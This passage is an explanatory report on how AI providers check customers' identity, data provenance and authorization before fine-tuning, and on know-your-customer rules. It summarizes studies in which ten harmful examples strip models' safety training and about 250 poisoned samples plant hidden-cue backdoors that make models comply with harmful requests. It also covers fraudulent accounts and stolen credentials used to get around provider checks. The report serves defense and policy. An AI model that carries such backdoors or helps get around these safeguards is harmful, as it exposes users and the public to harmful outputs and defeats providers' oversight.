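# Verifying the source and authorization of customer data before fine-tuning a powerful AI model

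## What is checked before a customer fine-tunes a model, and why?

Fine-tuning trains an existing AI model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. Its developer has then trained it to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones. Several companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies the examples, and the provider, the company that holds the model, runs the training on its own machines and gives the customer access to the result.

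Fine-tuning carries a risk that ordinary use of a chatbot does not, because the customer's data changes the model. A small amount of bad data can undo much of the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, so there is interest in checking, before training starts, who the customer is, where the data came from, whether the people with rights in the data have agreed to its use, and whether the examples are safe to learn from.

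Most customers fine-tune models for mundane purposes. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, recommends the technique for classification, nuanced translation and output in a fixed format. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a fine-tuned model also needs fewer instructions in each request, so it answers faster and more cheaply. Other firms have knowledge that general models lack. C3 AI, a business software company, uses an in-house programming system that does not appear in public training data. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that models that could only look up the relevant material passed 11 percent of the company's coding tests. Adding agents and tools raised the pass rate to around 60 percent, but each response then took roughly two minutes.

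Demand for fine-tuning has continued even as providers have changed what they offer. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, OpenAI will accept no new fine-tuning jobs after January 6, 2027. But Microsoft counts hundreds of customers for fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o models, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers fine-tuning of Amazon's Nova models. A firm can also avoid providers and their checks by fine-tuning an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Thomson Reuters has done this, according to Lorica.

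### One job from start to finish

Suppose a furniture shop wants a model that answers buyers in the shop's own style. Each training example is one line in a text file, containing a standing instruction, a message, and the answer the shop wants. The instruction might be to reply on the shop's behalf, politely and in under sixty words. The message might come from a buyer whose table arrived with a scratched leg. In the answer, the shop apologizes, offers a new leg or a partial refund, and asks for the order number. A few hundred such lines, perhaps adapted from the shop's old emails, make up the dataset.

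Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as finding the change in the parameters, Δθ, that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

For example number i, sᵢ is the standing instruction, uᵢ is the message and aᵢ is the target answer. θ stands for the original parameters, and p is the probability that the changed model gives to the target answer. An answer with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. Training lowers the sum, so it raises the probability of whatever answers the file contains. The sum has no term for the model's earlier safety training and is calculated the same way for an apology about a table leg as for advice on committing a crime,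 so protection has to come from outside this calculation.

Microsoft's guide describes the whole sequence. To start a job, a customer needs an account, a subscription and a project. Some employees' roles allow them to train a model, but only those with a higher role may put it into service. The customer then picks a model from a list, which in May 2026 included GPT-4.1, open to customers generally, and GPT-5, which Microsoft offered for fine-tuning only in a private preview.

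The service next checks the uploaded file automatically to confirm that it has the right format and text encoding and is smaller than 512 megabytes. A fine-tuning job needs at least ten examples, and both OpenAI and Microsoft advise starting with about fifty. Training takes minutes to hours, depending on the model and the size of the dataset. After each epoch, or full pass through the file, the service saves a checkpoint, a working copy of the model at that point.

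The provider then tests the model. OpenAI assesses it in 13 categories of harm, such as threats and advice on illegal acts, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft screens the training data before the job and the model after it, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. If the customer pauses a job, Microsoft evaluates the unfinished model for safety before making it available.

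A model that passes runs on the provider's machines. The shop's website sends it questions through an API, a channel by which one program makes requests of another, and the parameters never leave the provider. The customer can later fine-tune the finished model again. To find out what shaped a model built this way, the provider needs the records for every earlier job as well as those for the latest file.

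### Five separate claims

By the time the furniture shop submits its job, it has stated or implied five claims that a provider might verify. People easily confuse them, because a reassuring answer about one tends to make the others seem more credible. The table names each claim and gives a case in which it is true but another claim is false.

| Claim | What the customer claims | True, and yet... |
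|---|---|---|
| Identity | It is the person or organization it says it is | A real bank, fully verified, uploads examples that teach harmful answers |
| Access | The provider lets this customer, and this employee, customize this model | An employee with the right role trains on a file taken from a former employer |
| Provenance | The data came from where the customer says, with only the changes on record | The shop's emails are exactly what it says they are, but the buyers who wrote them never agreed to this use |
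| Authorization | Whoever holds rights in the data permits its use for this training | The author of a handbook on fraud gladly licenses it |
| Content | The examples are harmless | A thief opens an account under a false name and uploads a stolen collection of recipes |

Two of these claims, access and authorization, concern permission from different parties. The provider grants access and can verify it from its own account records. Authorization comes from whoever holds rights in the data, often someone with whom the provider has no dealings. Microsoft's division between employees who may train and employees who may deploy controls access, but it doesn't establish whether the buyers in the shop's archive would object.

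The claims are less independent when a provider has to verify them. It can't find out whether the rights holder agreed until it knows who the rights holder is, and that normally requires some record of where the data came from. Knowing the customer's identity also helps, because the provider can then cut off or sue a customer who lies about the data. This gives customers a reason to be truthful, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes about their own files.

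Checks across the stages of a job cover the five claims very unevenly. Account and role controls address access and, to a varying degree, identity. Screening addresses content, while the automatic check of format, encoding and size addresses none of the five. OpenAI's guide divides a job into building the dataset, uploading it, creating the job and evaluating the result, with no step for documenting where the examples came from or who agreed to their use. Yet the guide suggests using historical and logged data, which for the furniture shop would mean messages from real people.

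### Why a small file matters

Much of the case for checking goes back to a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford brief, summarizes the study for policymakers. The researchers used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, themselves. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, thirty in each of eleven categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The percentages below are the share of answers that received the worst grade.

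| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama 2 (7B, chat) | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (ordinary) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (ordinary) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 (7B, chat) | Alpaca (ordinary) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 (7B, chat) | Dolly (ordinary) | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting figures for the same model differ because the researchers used a different standing instruction with each dataset. The job with ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 at OpenAI. Henderson and colleagues point out that the models afterwards agreed to perform specific tasks the team had never trained them on. According to the brief, this happens because such fine-tuning removes the safeguards on what the model could already do, rather than adding new behavior.

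Microsoft tells customers that ten examples are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses. This is probably sound advice for the furniture shop, because the model has to learn a manner that is new to it, but training a model to stop refusing seems to take far fewer examples. Qi and colleagues suspect that safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model, which ten examples can then reverse. The ten-example minimum for files at Microsoft and OpenAI therefore offers no protection.

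Fine-tuning on ordinary data also weakened the model's safeguards, though less dramatically. This result is in some ways more awkward for a provider, because a customer could truthfully say that the uploaded data was harmless. The study used Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions and answers that researchers commonly use to make models more helpful. It suggests that the model may forget part of its earlier training as it learns something else, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for caution, but it doesn't determine which. Larger adjustments per training step generally weakened the safeguards further.

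A provider can limit the loss of safety from fine-tuning by mixing its own safety examples into the customer's file. In the study, mixing 100 refusal examples with 100 harmful ones lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training from 91.8 percent to 23.0 percent. With the Alpaca dataset, adding 500 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8 percent to 19.7 percent. The rate stayed above its original level in both cases. A separate set of training examples, which none of the screening tools in the study flagged, weakened the model's safety about as much as the openly harmful ones did.

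The 2023 figures measure whether the models would answer, not whether the answers would have helped anyone do harm. The models are also old, and OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The basic finding has held up better. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a range of attacks and defenses on newer open models under the same conditions and found that purely benign examples could still compromise safety training. An attack's effect depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with model size, and some attacks that had worked on earlier models were much less effective. A provider therefore has to measure its exposure on the models it sells rather than infer it from the 2023 table.

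Providers also have a legal reason to check customer data. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on defenses against harmful fine-tuning, holds the provider fully responsible for the customized model's safety because the model runs on the provider's machines, and it warns that the provider could be liable if the model gives harmful answers. The paper assumes that a share p of the customer's examples is harmful, the rest are ordinary, and the provider cannot tell them apart.

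*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) suggests that the share p may be the wrong thing to measure. The study, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, examined data poisoning, in which someone other than the customer tampers with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a request contained a hidden cue. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models learned from over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the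 largest models' training text.

Those experiments concern a model's original training, which the developer handles. The team also tested fine-tuning, which is more relevant to a provider, on Llama 3.1 8B and, through OpenAI's service, on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The hidden cue made the models comply with harmful requests they otherwise refused, and they behaved normally when it was absent. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success.

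A random spot check can easily miss poisoned examples in a large file. If a file of 1,000 lines contains 250 poisoned examples, a reviewer who reads 100 lines at random is practically certain to see some of them. If the same 250 are in a file of 100,000 lines, the chance that the reviewer sees none is about 0.9975¹⁰⁰, or 78 percent. If the damage depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the file, the second file is about as dangerous as the first and far harder to inspect by eye. A rule that tolerates a small percentage of bad lines would allow more of them in larger files.

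The figure of 250 may not apply in other settings, however, because it comes from models much smaller than today's strongest and from an attack that only made them produce nonsense. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behavior. The fine-tuning experiments partly address the question of harmful behavior, since they involved harmful requests, but they support the general point about numbers, not 250 as a threshold. Souly and colleagues add that there is less research on how easily an attacker could get data into a real fine-tuning dataset than on the equivalent attack on text from the public web.

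### Malicious, careless and deceived customers

These experiments suggest that three kinds of customer can end up with a dangerous model, and the five claims apply differently to each.

Malicious fine-tuning means training a model on purpose to help with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Identity and access checks affect whether a malicious customer gets as far as uploading a file, and how much they stand to lose if the provider catches them. Content checks apply to the file itself. Provenance and authorization checks do little to stop this customer, because someone who writes ten harmful examples themselves can truthfully state the examples' origin and needs nobody's permission to use them. Records of origin would expose the customer only if the harmful material came from somewhere else and they lied about it.

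A careless customer means no harm and does not foresee what the training will do. Henderson and colleagues imagine a company that customizes a model for a school app without realizing that the process has also removed safety measures. The company's identity and access may be in order, and all of its data harmless. The claim most likely to fail is authorization, because a firm that has held an archive for years can easily assume it may use the material however it likes. But safeguards can be lost even when all five claims are true. The claims describe the customer and the data, not how training changes the model, so the loss has to be found by testing the finished model. Similar side effects are known from commercial practice. When Thomson Reuters first tried simple fine-tuning, Lorica reports, the models got better at the target tasks and worse at others. The Stanford brief recommends at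 least warning customers that the original safeguards may not survive.

A deceived customer is the victim of data poisoning. Souly and colleagues note that organizations often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. The customer is who it says it is, has the right to use the service and may hold a signed license for the data, but it unknowingly makes false claims about the data's source and content. A record of who produced and altered each part of the file is most relevant here because it narrows down where the tampering could have happened, but it doesn't prove that the contractors listed were honest. The customer's own tests may not reveal the problem, because the model misbehaves only when someone supplies the attacker's cue.

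The provider may not be able to distinguish these customers by the file alone. The same harmful lines could come from a fraudster, a firm that never read its own archive, or a firm whose contractor secretly added them. The provider should reject the file in every case, but whether it should also close the account, send a warning or help trace the contractor depends on the kind of customer.

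## How do AI companies check who the customer is?

A provider can reject a file of harmful examples without knowing who sent it, but it needs an identity check to sue the sender or stop them from returning under another name. OpenAI and Anthropic compare a person's face with their government ID and ask firms for registration details. Microsoft has relied more on application forms and its existing relationships with business customers. All three apply their checks to selected products, which have included fine-tuning only at some times and for some methods.

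### OpenAI's organization verification

OpenAI may require business verification, identity verification or both before it gives a customer access to certain products, features or models. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* sets out the requirements as of late 2026.

For the business part, the shop enters its legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its registered or operating address and, if OpenAI asks, a tax or business registration number. OpenAI may also ask for official documents, a description of what the shop does or intends to do with the models, and evidence that the employee filling in the form is authorized to act for the shop. It may then compare the answers with government registration or tax records, verify the documents, and run what it calls compliance or risk screening. OpenAI does not explain on its help page what the risk screening covers. It approves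 the submission, declines it or asks for more information.

To verify their identity, the employee photographs an original, physical, unexpired government ID from a supported country or territory, and takes a selfie if OpenAI requests one. Passports, driver's licenses and residence permits qualify. OpenAI doesn't accept scans, screenshots or digital licenses on a phone, presumably because copies are easier to alter or share. Each person can verify only one account or organization, and OpenAI may block access for someone who tries to verify several.

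Approval for one product or workspace doesn't necessarily carry over to another, and some features need a separate review. For example, access to OpenAI's Trusted Access program for cybersecurity work depends on the approved organization and project. A customer that fails a check keeps the access it already had.

The first version, from April 2025, was simpler. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, OpenAI required a government ID from a supported country, and one ID could verify one organization every 90 days. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) adds that some organizations might not qualify. The reported requirements did not include business records, so the process mainly checked a person rather than the organization. Someone with a single passport could have verified four or five organizations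 in a year. The current page mentions no waiting period after which a person may verify a second organization.

OpenAI explained at the launch that a "small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies. It did not answer when IT Brew asked which threats it had in mind. One may have been copying. In January of that year, Bloomberg had reported that Microsoft's security researchers saw people they linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

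### When OpenAI's check covered fine-tuning

OpenAI did require the ID check for one kind of fine-tuning, called reinforcement fine-tuning. The furniture shop's job is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from fixed target answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer instead supplies a grader, a program that scores the model's own attempts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When OpenAI released reinforcement fine-tuning for its o4-mini reasoning model in 2025, it offered the feature to "verified organizations," according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates*.

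In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced supervised fine-tuning for GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model. Every paid tier of API customer could use it, according to McKay, in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. Yet Qi and colleagues had used supervised fine-tuning to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. OpenAI seems to have based its ID requirement on how advanced the model was, and hardly at all on what training could do to it. Its launch message, which a developer quoted in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on the company's forum, described verification as a way to unlock "the most advanced models and capabilities."

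At least one honest researcher passed OpenAI's identity check easily. In *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, Greenblatt reports that someone on the account had to upload pictures of their ID and face, which OpenAI accepted immediately. The account may also have needed a certain spending history, though spending $1,000 was enough to reach the top tier. OpenAI learned nothing from either requirement about what the researcher wanted to train.

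OpenAI has since restricted who can fine-tune, which matters more than the ID check. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on July 2 it also cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. A fraudster can no longer open a new account and fine-tune there, even with convincing documents, but could still use a stolen or purchased older account until the service takes its last jobs in January 2027.

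### Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic uses Persona Identities, a verification company, to collect documents. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals should have a physical government photo ID ready, and a phone in case they need to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organization also needs its legal name, address and business registration number. An earlier version of the page covered only individuals.

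Anthropic may ask customers to verify their identity when they try to use "certain capabilities," during routine checks of the platform, or for other safety and compliance reasons. Its page does not name the capabilities or mention fine-tuning. Customers get several attempts to pass and can then ask Anthropic to review their case. OpenAI lets only some customers retry or appeal, and its staff cannot manually override a result.

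Anthropic also wants to know who owns a corporate customer, which a passport cannot show. Since November 12, 2026, its usage policy has explicitly barred companies that are headquartered in a region it does not support, or that are controlled or majority-owned by people or organizations there, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). A registration number can show that a firm exists, but the provider may need other records to find out who owns it. Banks routinely check ownership under know-your-customer rules.

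Microsoft began with a stricter system and has since narrowed it. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Launches Azure OpenAI* (2023) reported that when the Azure OpenAI service launched in January 2023, developers had to apply and describe their intended use before they got access. Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* later restricted customers to the uses they had selected on a registration form and allowed Microsoft to ask them to verify the information again. Fine-tuning through the service would have fallen under the same rule. Microsoft asked applicants for its restricted services to use a work email address and told them to expect an answer in five to ten business days. This is much slower than an automated ID check, but it gives someone time to read what the customer plans to do.

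Customers now need the form only to ask Microsoft to turn its guardrails, the filters around a model, partly or fully off, or to change how it monitors for abuse. They can request these changes only if they have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible program, though any customer can adjust how strictly the guardrails treat different kinds of content. The form still has some bearing on fine-tuning, because a customer who weakens a model's own safeguards through training and also has the filters turned off would remove two layers of protection.

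Fine-tuning is easier to get. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists the technique as generally available for o4-mini, the model for which OpenAI required an ID, and in April 2026 Microsoft offered it from thirteen regions. Microsoft also advertised itself as the only provider of GPT-4o fine-tuning from April 2026 and invited new customers to bring their training data and existing OpenAI code. As OpenAI closes its own fine-tuning service, Microsoft's decisions about whom to admit matter more.

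| Company and period | What the company checks | What the check guards | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Government ID and face; one organization per ID every 90 days | The most advanced models and features | Behind the check for o4-mini, open to all paid tiers for GPT-4.1 nano |
| OpenAI, late 2026 | Physical ID, selfie, business records; one account or organization per person | Selected products, models and programs | Closed to new customers |
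| Anthropic, late 2026 | Physical ID, selfie, registration number for firms | Unnamed capabilities; routine integrity checks | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft, from 2023 | Application form with intended use | The whole Azure OpenAI service | Behind the form, as part of the service |
| Microsoft, late 2026 | Existing relationship with Microsoft, plus a request for approval | Turning off guardrails or changing abuse monitoring | Generally available for o4-mini |

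### What a pass proves

A customer who passes the most thorough version of these checks has shown that a document looks genuine, that the face on camera matches it, that a firm with the name they gave is on an official register, and perhaps that they may act for the firm. The checks give the provider a named person or firm to act against and make it harder for a banned customer to open a second account.

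Verifying a customer's identity reveals very little about their intent. OpenAI may ask firms about their intended use, and Microsoft's form required firms to state it, but in both cases the customer writes the answer. A stated purpose is most useful later, when the provider can compare it with what the customer does. None of the three companies asks during verification where a customer's training examples came from or who agreed to their use.

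The largest gap is that verification takes a few minutes and doesn't show who uses the account afterwards, which may be for years. Programs usually identify themselves to an AI service with an API key, a long string that works like a password, and anyone who has the key can act as the customer. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that criminals "just hijack the credential," and called OpenAI's check a "baby step." She wants companies to also watch for abnormal account behavior. She noted that OpenAI verifies an organization but not its individual users, while Microsoft's sign-in system connects to the customer's own staff accounts. That connection can help show which employee started a fine-tuning job, unless someone has taken over the employee's account.

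AI companies know less about the customer's own users. If the furniture shop puts its model on its website, OpenAI knows the shop but not the people asking about scratched tables. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a stable code to each user's requests so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the whole organization. It also leaves the developer to stop a blocked user from opening another account. A verified customer who had fine-tuned a model to be harmful could therefore let strangers use it, and OpenAI might have no way to tell those strangers apart.

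Resale makes it harder for AI companies to know who is using their models. Since November 20, 2026, companies that pass on direct access to OpenAI's models have needed its approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). They must also apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards and investigate suspected misuse. An app that only builds a model into its own features doesn't need this approval. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, suggests what OpenAI was responding to. It describes b.ai, a reseller with more than two million users, which let people sign in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. Other resellers used pools of accounts to sell access at 5 to 30 percent of the official price. Correctly identifying the owner of such an account would not have identified the people using it.

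### Known failures

Most of the evidence that customer checks fail concerns accounts in general, and little of it shows someone defeating an ID check. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) does not specify whether any of the accounts had passed an ID check. Anthropic later strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which suggests that some of the fraudulent accounts came through sign-up routes with lighter checks. Also in February, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees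 had got around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

These campaigns used the models' answers to train rival models elsewhere, so they were not fine-tuning jobs. ID checks can help more against this kind of copying than against malicious fine-tuning. The copying took more than 16 million exchanges spread over thousands of accounts, and a limit of one account per person would make it much more expensive. Malicious fine-tuning can succeed with one account and a handful of examples, so the limit would not affect someone willing to use their own passport.

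Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) accuses a group it calls Storm-2139 of using customers' exposed credentials to enter AI accounts, including accounts for the Azure OpenAI service, and reselling the access. Microsoft does not discuss whether the customers had been through an ID check, but the accounts were genuine, so a check at sign-up would have been right to approve them. Investigators who followed the customers' records would have found the victims. To find the suspects, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024, obtained a court order to seize a website, and later named four developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The group produced abusive images and is not known to have fine-tuned a model. Whether a thief could fine-tune one with a stolen credential would probably depend on the credential's permissions.

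There are also market prices for fake accounts, though they mostly concern a weaker check. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what sellers charge to get a new account past SMS verification, in which a platform texts a code to a phone number. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

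| Country | Average price of one fake SMS verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The platform doesn't check ID in any of these purchases. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules, so ID checks by phone companies can also raise the price. At the American average, verifying 24,000 accounts would cost about $6,200, and at the Japanese average about $118,000. The second sum might stop a petty scammer, but it is small for a company that trains AI models. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's service succeeded 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. The index covers over 500 platforms, such as TikTok and Amazon, and its averages are not prices for accounts at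 an AI company.

*SecuritySnack*, from the security firm DomainTools, comes closest to a price list for accounts that have passed an ID check. It describes a wholesaler of TikTok accounts whose stock included a category labeled as verified under China's real-name rules. This is a seller's advertisement for social media accounts, so it is weak evidence about AI services. But it suggests a problem that better document checks would not fix, because a real person can pass the check honestly and then sell the account.

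### The cost to honest customers

Honest customers can also be refused without knowing why. A developer who signed as Mike L described such a refusal in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on OpenAI's forum. Persona, which OpenAI was also using, confirmed his ID on August 8, 2025. OpenAI still refused him access, gave no reason and did not let him try again, and he wrote that his projects had stopped. Only his account is available, and the refusal may have been justified. But if his account is accurate, OpenAI based its decision on something other than the ID, which he could neither identify nor correct. OpenAI still does not give customers further details about specific decisions. Explaining refusals would help honest applicants fix mistakes, but it would also help dishonest ones adjust their next attempt.

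Many failures probably have more ordinary causes. Anthropic attributes most of its own to problems that a customer can fix by retaking the photo in better light or using another document. Neither company's help page gives the number of refusals or the share that were wrong, so the false positive rate (the share of harmless customers that a check wrongly flags) is unknown.

Some people and companies are excluded because of where they or their owners are, regardless of their conduct. OpenAI accepts IDs only from the countries and territories it supports. An immigrant from elsewhere may be able to use a residence permit or an employment authorization card, but someone still living in an unsupported country probably has no suitable document. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its ownership rule also excludes a firm in Paris with a majority owner in Shanghai, even if the firm's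 intended use is harmless.

Limits meant for fraudsters also affect people with complicated business affairs. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a developer complained that the 90-day limit applied however many organizations a person administered. Under the 2025 rule, the owner of two small companies could wait three months and verify the second. Now the owner apparently has to find someone else to do it. Microsoft's requirement is also hard on small firms like the furniture shop, which is unlikely to have an account team at Microsoft. The shop has no reason to switch the guardrails off, but a small laboratory that studies abusive content might.

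Identity checks also create a privacy risk, because a customer can change a leaked password but not their face. Under Anthropic's arrangement, Persona holds the ID and selfie images. Anthropic views them on Persona's system when needed, such as to review an appeal, and doesn't keep copies. Anthropic's contracts limit how its partners may use the data. This arrangement reduces the number of copies, but it also means that one outside firm holds documents from different AI companies' customers. Developers on OpenAI's forum raised this worry as soon as verification began. One asked what would happen to the biometric data if a partner went bankrupt or got hacked, and another in the same thread canceled their recurring payments. When OpenAI required the check for reinforcement fine-tuning, a developer replied to the announcement that it sounded cool but that handing over a government ID was "a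 smidge too high" a risk. A fraudster can avoid that risk by buying an account that someone else has verified.

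## What do know-your-customer rules require?

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules are legal duties to identify customers, assess their risk, keep records and report suspicious activity. Banks must also keep monitoring an account after it is opened, which goes further than the ID checks at AI companies. Since 2023, researchers and the US government have proposed similar duties for companies that rent out computing power. These proposals were mainly meant to address foreign rivals training huge new models and hackers renting servers, so they fit a small fine-tuning job poorly.

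### The banking model

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists six duties that American law, mainly the Bank Secrecy Act, places on financial institutions. The second column gives an example of how a fine-tuning service could carry out each one.

| Duty at a bank | Possible equivalent at a fine-tuning service |
|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Find the furniture shop in a business register and check its employee's passport |
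| Identify and verify the real owners | Establish who controls the shop or holds a large share of it |
| Assess risk | Consider the customer, the model and the type of training together |
| Look harder at risky customers | Ask a month-old company why it wants to train a strong model on laboratory protocols |
| Keep monitoring | Compare each new file with the customer's stated purpose |
| Report suspicious activity | Tell an authority about an apparent attempt at malicious fine-tuning |

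AI companies already do much of the first and some of the second. A fine-tuning service is in some ways better placed than a bank to monitor customers, because it holds the entire training file, while a bank sees the size and destination of a payment and must infer its purpose. For example, the service can notice if a furniture shop uploads a thousand lines about explosives.

Reporting is harder to transfer to fine-tuning. Banks report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a part of the US Treasury that regulates them, investigates crimes and gathers intelligence. FinCEN belongs to a group of 166 national units that share what they learn. In 2023, Egan and Heim found no established body for policing access to AI computing. A fine-tuning service can close a suspicious account, but unless someone collects reports of such accounts, the next service the customer tries won't know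 about it.

Finding a company's real owner is difficult even for banks. A beneficial owner is a person who ultimately controls a company or owns a large part of it, typically at least 25 percent. If five partners own equal shares of a firm, none of them reaches 25 percent, and the bank has to work out who is in control. Shell companies, which exist on paper and do little or no business, can hide the owner altogether. Egan and Heim hoped that a federal requirement for companies to report their owners, due to start in January 2024, would make owners harder to hide. In August 2026 the Treasury repealed the requirement for American companies (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Treasury repeals ownership reporting rules for US companies*). Foreign businesses must still report their non-American owners.

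Banks still have to identify the owners of their business customers. On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed adding to its rules an existing exception that lets banks avoid collecting the same information each time a customer opens another account. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) welcomes the change, arguing that repeated collection has little value and causes a lot of friction. Rechecking ownership before every fine-tuning job would cause similar friction, but if a service never rechecked, a fraudster could gain access by buying a company that had already passed.

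The history of banking also suggests that such duties need enforcement. Regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people split large sums across accounts or days, a practice called structuring that is now a crime. Compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on it in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide.

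### Commerce's 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed know-your-customer rules for American cloud providers, which rent out servers and storage. According to the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), foreign hackers were renting American servers, using them for attacks and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. The department also worried that the hackers would rent enough computing power to train AI models that could help with the attacks.

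AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has the full text of the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The rule would have required each cloud provider to write and follow a customer identification program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and phone number, and the names of any beneficial owners. It could then have used documents or other evidence to form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer really was.

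Commerce decided not to require national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome. OpenAI therefore now requires more proof of identity than the proposal would have. The proposal was stricter about what happened after the initial identity check. Cloud providers would have had to record the IP address, date and time of each sign-in, periodically verify the customer's information again, and keep identity records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account. They would also have needed a plan for honest customers who failed verification, which might have helped the developer whom OpenAI refused without explanation in 2025.

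These duties applied to foreigners. Once a cloud provider had established that a customer and all its beneficial owners were "U.S. persons," the rest of the rule did not apply to that account. The term covered citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under American law and anyone located in the United States.

Under the proposal, a cloud provider could do business with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own identification program. The provider would have had to give Commerce a copy of that program within ten days of a request, and to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had failed to fix a problem. A business like b.ai, which let users pay anonymously, could hardly have met these terms, though the rule covered computing infrastructure, whereas b.ai resold access to models.

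A cloud provider could also apply for an exemption from the identification duties if it ran a program to detect abuse. The program would look for warning signs such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity and complaints from victims of identity theft. Commerce would also consider whether the company cooperated with investigators and joined a group that shared warnings. Litan, the Gartner analyst, wanted similar monitoring from OpenAI.

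Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The higher figure counts every American telecommunications reseller, most of which probably don't resell cloud services. Violations could have led to civil penalties of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For willful violations, the maximum was a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

### Whether it covered fine-tuning

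A separate part of the proposal required cloud providers to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Whether this included fine-tuning depends on three definitions.

The proposal defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power," which includes fine-tuning on even ten examples.

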